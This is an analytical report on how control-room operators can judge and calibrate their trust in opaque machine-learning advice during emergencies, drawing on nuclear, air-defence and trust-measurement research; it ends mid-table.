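# Opaque AI in safety-critical control rooms: trust and judgement in emergencies

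## AI advice in control rooms: what it does and how far it is used

A control room is where a small team monitors and controls a system that is too large or too dangerous to manage on the spot, such as a power station, a chemical plant, an electricity grid, a sector of airspace or a region's ambulances. In this report, "operator" means anyone who decides and acts there, including plant operators, air traffic controllers, railway signallers and emergency dispatchers. Operators seldom see the system directly, so they rely on gauges, screens and what people tell them by phone or radio.

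Software has helped control-room operators for decades, mostly by holding pressures and levels steady and by sounding alarms. Programmers wrote the rules for that software, and engineers can look them up. A machine-learning system instead derives its rules from examples. It can name the likely cause of a disturbance or recommend a response, but its user usually cannot find out why it produced that output. This is called opacity, and a system that its user knows only by its inputs and outputs is called a black box. Companies and laboratories now offer machine-learning systems to control rooms. Opacity is most difficult to deal with in an emergency, when an operator may have minutes or less to decide whether to follow the advice.

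### From alarm to emergency procedure

Most shifts at a nuclear plant are quiet. The crew compares readings, approves maintenance work, adjusts output and logs all of it. An alarm sounds when a reading crosses a preset limit, and for each alarm the crew has a response sheet listing probable causes, first checks and the automatic actions that should already have happened. Many alarms need no further response because the cause is a sticky valve or a bad sensor. If the problem persists, the supervisor opens the abnormal operating procedure for it, such as one for a failed pump or a slow leak, and the crew tries to return the plant to normal, often with the reactor still running. Once the protection system or the crew shuts the reactor down, everyone switches to the emergency operating procedures. The aim is then to keep the fuel cooled and the radioactive material inside, no longer to produce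 electricity.

A single fault can push dozens of readings past their limits within a minute, which engineers call alarm flooding. Andreas Bye of the Halden project, a nuclear safety research programme in Norway, notes in a conference paper that process industries have struggled with it for many decades (Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*). In the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The crew did not realise that a relief valve had stuck open, and cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. American plants afterwards rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as pressure, temperature and water level, so that a crew can protect the fuel even before it knows which accident it has. Procedure writers have therefore worked for over forty years to make the right diagnosis less urgent. An AI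 diagnosis may save the crew time, but it may also lead them back to acting on the name of an accident when they should be acting on the readings.

Operators in other control rooms follow shorter versions of the same sequence. An air traffic controller gets an alert when the projected tracks of two aircraft come too close, and has perhaps a minute or two to order a turn or a climb. A grid operator who sees an overloaded line works from switching plans that colleagues computed beforehand. A dispatcher asks scripted questions while the caller is on the phone.

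### Four stages of the operator's work

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, commonly divide an operator's work into detection, situation assessment, response planning and action. Bye expects that AI could support all four, though what it would have to get right differs a good deal between stages.

Detection means noticing that something has changed. A machine-learning system can group the alarms that follow from a single fault, hold back those that add nothing, or pick up a slow drift in a sensor long before any limit trips. Halden researchers were already checking instrument signals for such drift in the 1990s, using what they called neuro-fuzzy systems, which Bye says people would call machine learning today. Filtering alarms has a drawback, however, because experienced operators often recognise the state of the plant from the pattern of a burst of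 alarms, and a filter that removes some of the alarms may also remove the pattern.

In situation assessment, the operator works out what is happening and how it is likely to develop. If coolant pressure is falling in a pressurised-water reactor, for example, the cause could be a leaking steam generator tube or a small break in a pipe inside the containment building, and the two need different remedies. Radioactivity in the steam lines points to the tube, while rising pressure and humidity in the building point to the pipe. A diagnostic model takes in all the readings at once and returns a score for each fault it covers. Bye leaves open whether such a tool must always be right or may offer hypotheses about the cause for the crew to explore. A tool that offers three possible causes for the crew to check can be useful at an error rate that would be too high if the crew were expected to accept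 a single answer from it.

Response planning means choosing what to do. A system may open the right procedure at the right step, or propose a switching sequence, a new heading for an aircraft or an ambulance to send. Nuclear procedures already specify most responses, so the software mainly selects among them. A large power grid has far more possible switching combinations than a person could search, so a system may recommend one that no operator would have thought of, which makes it hard to judge.

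Action means carrying out the plan, which software can also do. Bye describes a machine-learning agent trained to control the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller was not usable. It worked perfectly after training. He thinks a nuclear plant could accept a similar agent if engineers limited its inputs and outputs, tested it for its intended use, and provided a separate safety system to handle the consequences of a failure. The safety case would then rest almost entirely on that conventional system, not the model. He does not think the field is ready for AI in the emergency shutdown system itself.

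A model that only gives advice may be harder to justify than one that moves a valve by itself in one part of the plant. The advisory model uses readings from the whole plant, so nobody can test it exhaustively, and the last barrier against its errors is the judgement of a person under pressure.

### How a model learns from data

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, thousands in a small one and billions in a large language model. Its developer trains it on examples. For fault diagnosis, one example might be ten minutes of readings from two hundred sensors together with the right answer, such as "tube leak, steam generator B". The formula turns the readings into a score for every fault on a list. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the scores are useless at first. A training program measures the error in the scores, works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly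 would reduce it, makes those changes and moves on to the next examples. After many thousands of rounds the errors are small. The developer then freezes the numbers and tests the model on examples kept out of the training, to find out whether it has learned general patterns or only memorised its cases.

The model learns a set of numbers without anyone writing down a rule, and no single number represents a statement like "radioactivity in the steam line means a tube leak". The range of situations in its training examples is called the training distribution, and good results on held-back cases from that range are weak evidence of how the model will perform outside it. If the real fault is missing from its list, a simple diagnostic model will still give its highest score to one of the listed faults.

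Real plants produce plenty of records of normal running but almost none of serious accidents, so developers of plant models often turn to simulators. A nuclear training simulator is a copy of the control room with physics software behind it, and a developer can use such software to run a pipe break a thousand times with different break sizes, locations and power levels. Each run comes with the correct label, because the developer chose the fault. When the software firm Nuclearn announced a partnership with the simulator maker GSE Solutions in August 2026, its co-founder Jerrold Vincent called simulators one of the richest sources of plant-specific data for an AI system (Nuclearn, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for accident data. A model trained this way also learns the simulator's approximations, and it gets no examples of faults that nobody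 thought to program.

### Nuclear plants: documents first

In October 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that AI had been offered for use in operations at nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors that year and accepted at most of them, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site ITHome, *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. Plants mainly accepted help with paperwork. They produce enormous quantities of documents to prove that they comply with regulations and to record how they dealt with past problems, and the people who know those records well are retiring.

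The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, worked on it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes safety among plant owners; the Electric Power Research Institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association. The three bodies chose the company through a competitive solicitation, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). In August, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that NIVA was available to all the bodies' member plants. The announcement gives no count of the plants or people using NIVA, so it doesn't show how widely the tool is used.

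One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other finds records of comparable events at other plants. NIVA is built on a family of retrieval models that Atomic Canyon trained on 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Models of this type convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and returns an answer with citations to the original documents. A user who doubts the answer can read the source, which makes the model's opacity much less of a problem when there is time to do so.

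Bye makes an important distinction between uses of AI inside and outside what he calls the control loop, the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including the operators' own work. Document search by engineers is outside the loop. An error there can still lead to a mistake in maintenance or design that goes unnoticed until an operator has to deal with it, but people have time to catch it. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by critics of the industry's plans, describes a more contentious use outside the loop, generating licensing documents with language models in the hope of faster approval. The standard inside the loop is much stricter. Bye remarks that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

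American plants' use of AI appears to extend beyond documents. Equipment AI, which Nuclearn launched in July (Nuclearn, 2026), combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to diagnose equipment faults and distinguish nuisance alarms from real ones. The company says several plants use it, but does not name them or give accuracy figures. Its stated users are mostly engineers, and the announcement does not describe it controlling any equipment.

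NIVA is due to move the same way, with a pilot of a troubleshooting assistant planned for late 2026. The assistant would suggest likely failure points and take plant staff through a problem step by step, again with citations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine also says earlier field work proved that the models run without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate. Nuclearn and GSE plan to build decision support for operators as part of their partnership. PRO-AID, an older research system from Argonne National Laboratory that diagnoses faults in real time, had not reached a commercial plant by April 2025 (Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*).

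A specialist named Zhao says in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) that the industry is not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. According to ITHome, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that he does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant in the short or long term. But at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium, Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy official, described a future in which AI and nuclear power advance each other. 404 Media's *'Atoms for Algorithms'* reports that speakers there described AI designing, building and even running plants, though they were describing a vision, not an actual plant.

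China's best-known proposal, "AI for ADANES", is also further from use than its name suggests. It is a road map for using AI in every phase of a nuclear plant's life, including control. The plant would be an Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) records the road map's release in Shanghai on 17 July. The plan combines measured data with physics-based models and expert knowledge, which He Yuan, the project's technical director, presents as a way to reconcile black-box AI with nuclear safety requirements. A Chinese news report, Sun and Zheng's *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (2026), describes the conflict as already resolved, but no operating plant exists to confirm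 this. The facility meant to verify the design is still under construction, and The Star's *‘1,000-year source’* (2026) expects it to start up in 2027.

### Grids, air traffic and dispatch

Electricity grids have used AI in live operation the longest, for forecasting. Grid operators have for years used machine-learning predictions of demand, wind and sunshine to plan their reserves. AI advice on switching is at an earlier stage. Since 2019, the French transmission company RTE has run competitions in which AI agents try to keep a simulated network from overloading.

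In 2019 the British air traffic control provider NATS tested cameras and image recognition at Heathrow to detect when a landing aircraft had left the runway in low cloud. With the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, it has also developed AI agents that direct traffic in a digital copy of real airspace. Emergency dispatch has gone furthest in testing AI advice with the people who would receive it. In Copenhagen, researchers ran a randomised trial of a model that flags suspected cardiac arrest during emergency calls. These cases show what has been possible in each sector, but not how many control rooms had such systems by late 2026.

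Across the sectors, forecasting and search are in daily use, fault diagnosis is starting to come into use, and people still make the decisions. That is a safeguard only if they can decide well. A senior member of the engineers' association IEEE warned in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* against over-reliance on poorly understood models in extraordinary situations, which have the fewest examples to learn from. Suppose the pressure alarm sounds in the reactor described earlier, and the model diagnoses a tube leak in steam generator B. The radiation monitor on that steam line reads normal, perhaps because the monitor is slow or the model is wrong. The operator has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis while the pressure is still falling, without being able to see what it is based on.

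## What opacity hides from an operator, and why it matters more in an emergency

A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out why it produced a particular output. The same system may be opaque to an operator but clear to the engineer who built it. An operator may know that a diagnostic model compares pressures, levels and flows with patterns learned from examples, and still not know why it has just diagnosed a tube leak rather than a pipe break. The operator cannot tell which readings the diagnosis depended on or how they led to it.

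### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a vendor keeps its model from competitors or attackers. The second is lack of expertise. A plant may receive all the code and documentation, but few operators have the specialist skill to read them. The third is the scale of the calculation, which can be too large for anyone to follow, including the people who wrote the training program.

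A contract or a regulator can force a vendor to disclose its model, and a plant can train its staff or hire a specialist. Neither measure does much to make a very large model understandable, because a utility that demands the whole model receives a file of millions or billions of numbers.

An experiment on a small language model shows how little a model's numbers explain by themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) took a freely available model with about a billion adjustable numbers and trained it further on questions and answers about boiling-water reactors. Lee could read every number in the model but still had to experiment on it to find where the reactor knowledge was stored. Lee measured which units in one of the last layers had changed most in average activity, then switched off the top six while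 the model answered test questions.

Lee scored the answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, which does not test whether they are true. The extra training had raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150. Switching off all six units lowered it to 0.139, and switching off one of them alone made no difference. The six units therefore account for 0.011 of a gain of 0.123, less than a tenth, so most of what the model learned is stored or backed up elsewhere. Lee sees the result as a step towards tracing expertise to a small set of components, but even a complete map of this kind would only show where a body of knowledge is, and would not explain a particular answer to a waiting operator.

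A model can also be opaque to the operator but not to its developer. For example, a diagnostic tool might consist of forty if-then rules but show the operator only "tube leak, steam generator B". Any engineer with the list of rules could explain that output in a few minutes, but the operator could not. Developers have an advantage with large models too, because they can rerun a case with one reading changed, see whether the diagnosis changes, and spend a week on it if necessary. When a vendor describes a system as explainable, it is worth asking who can explain it and how long that takes.

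### Opaque, unreliable and unpredictable

Opacity is different from unreliability, though people often confuse them, and a system can easily have one without the other. The tank controller that Bye described was a trained agent, so it was opaque, but it worked perfectly in its one task. A rule that every fall in pressure means a tube leak would be completely transparent and often wrong.

Unpredictability is different from opacity. A diagnostic model with fixed parameters normally gives the same scores for the same readings, so an operator who has used it for years may be able to predict its output without knowing what produces it. Dice are unpredictable even though everyone understands how they work.

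These distinctions matter because reliability can make up for opacity. People sensibly rely on many things they can't explain, such as painkillers and pocket calculators, because these have a long record of working in the conditions where people use them. Anyone who argues against relying on an opaque adviser therefore has to show that its record is not enough in an emergency.

### The argument, step by step

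The usual worry about opaque advice in emergencies comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator cannot see the grounds of this output.
2. Without the grounds, the operator cannot tell whether the output is right in this case.
3. The system's past record does not cover this emergency.
4. So whether the operator follows the output or rejects it, the decision is a guess.

Suppose a model diagnoses a tube leak in steam generator B, but the radiation monitor on the steam line reads normal. If the screen showed that the diagnosis depended mostly on the generator's water level, which was rising although nobody had fed it more water, the operator would have reason to suspect a slow monitor, because a leak from the high-pressure side would raise the level that way. If the diagnosis depended instead on a small difference between two pressure sensors that had been drifting apart for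 a month, the operator would have good reason to set the diagnosis aside. An opaque model displays the same words in both situations, and perhaps the same score.

On an ordinary day, an operator who cannot judge whether a model is right in the case at hand can still rely on its record. If the model has been right in 95 of the last 100 disturbances of the same kind, the operator can go by those odds. Opacity therefore matters more when there is no relevant record, which is most plausible in an emergency.

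"Guess" is slightly too strong a word for the conclusion. A model may well do better than chance in situations far outside its record, and the operator may have grounds for thinking so, but has no idea how much better. That is worse than knowingly taking a one-in-twenty risk, because it doesn't help the operator decide how much effort to spend looking for other evidence.

### Why a good record may not cover the emergency

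Serious accidents are so rare that a plant will have little or no record of how its model performs in them. A vendor may correctly report that its model diagnosed 99 per cent of last year's disturbances, but if nearly all of those were sticking valves and failing pumps, a model that could not recognise any major accident would have scored the same.

How much this matters depends on the control room. Dispatchers in a large city take calls about cardiac arrest all the time, so a model for such calls can build up a track record on the emergency it is meant for. The argument is much weaker there than in a nuclear plant.

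Simulators fill part of the gap for nuclear plants, but they leave other problems. Cho and Lee (2026) name three in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*: models may behave unpredictably in scenarios outside their training distribution, false signals from faulty instruments can mislead them, and their performance can drop because simulator data differ from plant data. Cho and Lee are designing a diagnostic display for a commercial plant, and they mention these problems as known barriers without measuring them. How often each occurs is therefore an open question, though their causes are fairly easy to see.

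A typical diagnostic model in effect assigns every possible combination of readings to one of the faults on its list, even combinations unlike any of its training examples. Many models then turn their raw scores into percentages by raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three faults become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The percentages for the listed faults have to add up to 100, so none is left for "none of these". Raw scores can also grow as the readings move further from the boundary between two faults, even when no training example lies in that direction. A model's displayed confidence can therefore be very high for the accidents least like its training examples. In a made-up case, if an unfamiliar accident produced raw scores of 9, 3 and 1, the display would show 99.7 per cent for the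 leading fault.

Sensors are also more likely to fail in an accident than in normal operation, because steam, heat and water damage them. If every simulated example had working sensors, the model learned that a normal radiation reading always means a clean steam line. One broken monitor can then produce a combination of readings that no state of the plant would produce if every sensor worked, so the simulator never generated it. Developers can add sensor faults to the training examples, which helps with the faults they think of.

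A perfect record also doesn't show which readings the model used. Suppose every tube leak in training came with both radiation in the steam line and a rising water level. A model that used only the radiation and a model that used only the water level would have identical records on those cases, but they would disagree if the radiation monitor failed.

Small differences between a simulator and a real plant can matter. Simulation software may treat a heat exchanger as clean when the real one has years of deposits in it, and simulated readings may lack the noise of real ones. An experienced operator would hardly notice these differences, but a model learns whatever distinguishes the faults in its training examples, which can include patterns that exist only in the software. Testing the model on held-back simulator runs will not expose the problem, because those runs come from the same software.

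One remedy is a second program that alerts the operator to situations beyond the range of the AI's training data. *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025) describes such a "discrepancy checker" for NAMAC, an experimental system that recommends actions to nuclear operators. Earlier versions used a limited set of rules about permitted bounds, and the team is now trying to add explanations from a language model. The paper is a short outline and contains no test results.

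A checker of this kind would be a real improvement, since the operator would at least know when the record no longer covered the situation. But limits on individual readings can miss an unusual combination of readings that are each within range. And when the warning does appear, the operator loses the advice when it would be most welcome.

### Conventional automation and colleagues are opaque too

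Operators have always depended on people and machines whose workings they cannot see, so it is fair to ask what opaque AI changes. A shift supervisor who recognises a tube leak from experience can't lay out the calculation behind that judgement, and people's explanations of their own judgements are often unreliable. Conventional automation can be just as opaque to its operator, and two well-known accidents from before modern machine learning support this point.

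At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve behind the first, and by then the core had suffered severe damage. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, counts the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

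The light worked as designed. It showed only that the signal to the valve was off, but the crew took it to mean that the valve was shut, and so overlooked the possibility that it was still open. Even a device with a single input can therefore be opaque to its operator and mislead them. We can learn little else about machine learning from the accident, because any engineer could have found the flaw in the wiring drawings and fixed it with a position sensor, whereas a trained model has no equivalent drawing. The light was also one cause among several. IChemE lists an unavailable backup system, the layout of the cooling pipes and an excess of alarms as well, and nobody can say whether a better light alone would have saved the core.

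The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are closer to AI advice, because a computer classified what the operators saw. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

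The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies eight contributory factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about the airspace around them. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

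The Tornado's crew also had an opacity problem. Their transponder should have replied automatically to the battery's radio challenge and identified the aircraft as friendly. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right position, but the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. As at Three Mile Island, people mistook evidence that a device had been given a command for evidence that it had carried the command out.

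A second shootdown followed within two weeks. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so they could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready, and the missile hit a US Navy F-18. The false track reflected the system's opacity and unreliability. The launch happened because the system was also unpredictable to the officer, who did not foresee that the order would make it fire, even though its rule was fixed and simple.

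The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same airspace, and the board judged the system's software, displays and operating methods a poor match for such conditions. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less to confuse with a target. A trained model can have the same problem when a plant uses it outside the conditions that its training examples represent.

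Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, had warned about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he has some stake in the view that the shootdowns were predictable. But the two official reviews support his central point that operators had learned to trust the system too readily.

Still, people wrote Patriot's rules, so after the Tornado's loss investigators could read the classification criteria and conclude that they should have been tighter. A developer who finds a similar error in a large trained model usually has no such rule to tighten, and has to retrain the model and test whether the error has gone. Even with readable rules, the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish the exact causes. There is also no proof that the Patriot crew would have held fire if they had seen why the system classified the aircraft as it did, and a working radio might have helped them more.

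The best reply to the objection therefore concerns what happens after the output appears. A colleague has been through the same training, makes mistakes the crew has learned to expect, and can answer questions such as "what about the radiation monitor?" The answer may be partly a rationalisation, but it commits the colleague to claims about the plant that others can check. A colleague can also admit to being lost. With conventional automation, an engineer can look up the rule before the emergency and teach the crew its limits. Patriot instructors now do something similar, and Hawley reports that trainees learn how to query the system to check its classifications. With a large trained model there may be no rule to look up, which is a difference of degree for the operator but a much bigger difference for the people who prepare the operator.

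### An emergency leaves no time to inspect anything

Another objection is that an explanation is useless to someone who has no time to read it. The Patriot crew had less than a minute to decide about the Tornado and was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to the aviation publication FlightGlobal. No one in that position would have studied an explanation, however clear. If so, it makes little difference whether the system could have provided one.

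But many emergencies last longer than a minute. The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for over two hours, and a line of text stating what the light measured would have taken seconds to read. Operators can also inspect much of a model's reasoning before an emergency. A crew that has learned in the simulator why a model confuses tube leaks with drifting sensors can use a simple rule in the control room, such as distrusting that diagnosis when the two pressure readings disagree. If the model is opaque, the crew can only learn from individual mistakes, which helps only if later ones look similar.

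For decisions that really do take less than a minute, I think the objection mostly succeeds.

Someone must then decide beforehand when operators should follow the system, and the Patriot case shows how hard that is. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they are poor at staying vigilant through long quiet periods and at maintaining the broad awareness needed to intervene suddenly. If he is right, showing operators the grounds for a one-minute decision would add very little protection while giving them more to look at.

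### An output can be checked without its grounds

The most serious objection is that an operator who cannot see the grounds for an output can often still check whether it is right. A chemist can sample the water on the steam side for radioactivity, and the result will support or undermine the diagnosis of a tube leak however the model reached it. At Three Mile Island, a high temperature in the pipe behind the relief valve was a sign that the valve was still open, but the crew discounted the reading because the valve had been leaking slightly beforehand.

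This objection shows that the premise is false as a general claim, but it remains true where the operator has no independent evidence or cannot get it in time. Some of the most valuable advice is given in these situations. If a model predicts that a pump will fail in an hour, or recommends an unfamiliar switching sequence for a grid, the operator may have nothing to compare the advice with until the outcome is known.

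Opacity can also make a check misleading. The battery's radio challenge to the Tornado might have exposed the wrong classification, but it got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system also used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for identifying hostile missiles. The silence was therefore not further evidence for the classification, although it could easily have looked like confirmation. An operator who checks the tube leak against the water level in steam generator B could also mistake the reading for confirmation if the model used the same level sensor and the sensor is faulty. To know whether a check is independent, the operator has to know at least which readings the model used.

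Checking also takes skill, and skill fades when the system usually does the work. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

When nuclear crews can neither see the grounds for a model's advice nor check it, their symptom-based procedures often let them set it aside for a while. An emergency dispatcher has less room to do this, because they must decide whether to send an ambulance, and an ambulance sent as a precaution is not available to the next caller.

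## Calibrated trust: definition, measures and arithmetic

Trust is the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), and researchers still use it in studies of AI advice. In *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues apply it to nuclear plant operators who might ask a chatbot about the state of the plant. They distinguish the operator's trust from the system's trustworthiness.

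Reliance is whether the operator follows the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a diagnostic model but have no time to open its screen, or may doubt the model but follow it anyway because the pressure is falling and working out an alternative would take ten minutes.

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

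*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking carefully for evidence, and to ignore information that contradicts it. This bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. An operator can also over-rely on a model without showing the bias, for example by acting on the model's wrong diagnosis after checking every available reading and finding that they all support it. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, which researchers call an error of commission, or to miss a fault because the system raised no alert, which they call an error of omission.

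### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

Lee and See use calibration and resolution to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. Calibration is whether a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. Trusting it more than its capability warrants is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a model's accuracy ranges from 20 to 98 per cent in different conditions but the operator's trust hardly varies.

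Specificity is how closely an operator's trust is tied to particular functions or moments. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a model's diagnosis of pumps but not its diagnosis of leaks. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust also changes as the model's capability changes from moment to moment, such as when a sensor fails and trust drops.

People often use "calibrated trust" to mean trust that matches how reliable the system is both overall and in the case at hand. Trust can match overall reliability and still be badly wrong in a particular case. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 disturbances at a plant and gets 90 right. In 90 of the disturbances all the sensors work, and the model is right in 88. In the other 10 a sensor has failed, and the model is right in 2. An operator who gives every diagnosis a 90 per cent chance of being right matches the model's overall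 accuracy exactly. But when a sensor has failed, the diagnosis has only a 20 per cent chance of being right, so the operator is badly overconfident in the cases where a second opinion would help most.

If better resolution let the operator recognise the ten sensor failures, and the operator could diagnose six of them correctly without the model, the total would rise from 90 to 94. To recognise the failures, the operator needs a cue that is visible from outside the model, such as two pressure readings that disagree. Without such a cue, the best policy is to follow the model every time if it is right more often than the operator, and never if it isn't. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about errors that follow no pattern, since nobody can learn to spot them.

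### How experiments measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Questionnaires are easy to run, but they usually produce one number for a whole session. Li and colleagues note that a single rating can't show how trust changes over time, and that some researchers therefore estimate it continuously from signals such as heart rate and eye movements.

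Reliance is easier to observe than trust. In the usual experiment, a participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer.

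Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of measures that do:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

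Both leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because a final answer that matches both can't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement.

For example, an operator in a simulator diagnoses 50 faults and initially disagrees with the model on 20 of them. The model is right in 12 of these and the operator in 8. After seeing the advice, the operator switches to the model's diagnosis in 9 of the 12 cases where the model is right and 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. The agreement fraction is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent, and the switch fraction is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Relative AI reliance is 9 out of 12, also 75 per cent, but relative self-reliance is only 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent. The operator accepts three-quarters of the right advice and three-quarters of the wrong advice, and so does not distinguish between them.

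The two measures add up to 100 per cent whenever someone switches to right and wrong advice equally often. A total above 100 per cent means that the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice, so the sum is a quick test of whether they can tell the two apart.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had selected to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants kept a correct judgement against wrong advice in 71.9 per cent of cases and switched to correct advice in 29.6 per cent. They also turned down about 70 per cent of the advice that would have corrected them, so they mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the advice was. The two rates add up to 101.5, so the test gives little support to the researchers' reading of the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise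 wrong advice.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the model. They switched to correct advice in 38.9 per cent of cases and kept a correct judgement in 69.5 per cent, for a total of 108.3. They were modestly better at telling good advice from bad, but the rise in switching only just reached statistical significance.

Such measures are hard to use in a control room. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected a first judgement before showing the advice. In a real emergency, an operator may see the alarm and the model's diagnosis at the same moment, in which case there is no first judgement to record. A simulator exercise can create one by delaying the advice, but the operator's task then differs slightly from the real one. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, who may rely on advice quite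 differently from experienced plant operators.

### Why a rise in trust is not evidence of better calibration

Calibration is a relation between trust and reliability, so nobody can judge it from trust alone. A rise in trust may improve calibration if operators trusted the system too little, but it worsens calibration if their trust was already right or too high. A vendor who reports only that operators trust its model more after a training course has therefore not shown that the course improved their calibration.

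Even when trust is too low, raising it may not improve resolution. If trust rises equally for every case, the operator will accept more of the system's advice, both right and wrong. Whether that helps depends on how often the system is right and how much harm comes from accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

Reported trust also predicts behaviour only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed AI advice, and found a correlation of 0.425. The scores therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although people's willingness to switch to correct advice changed by nine percentage points.

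Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying case in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The model was right about 14 and wrong about 6. One group saw only the model's verdicts, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

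| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
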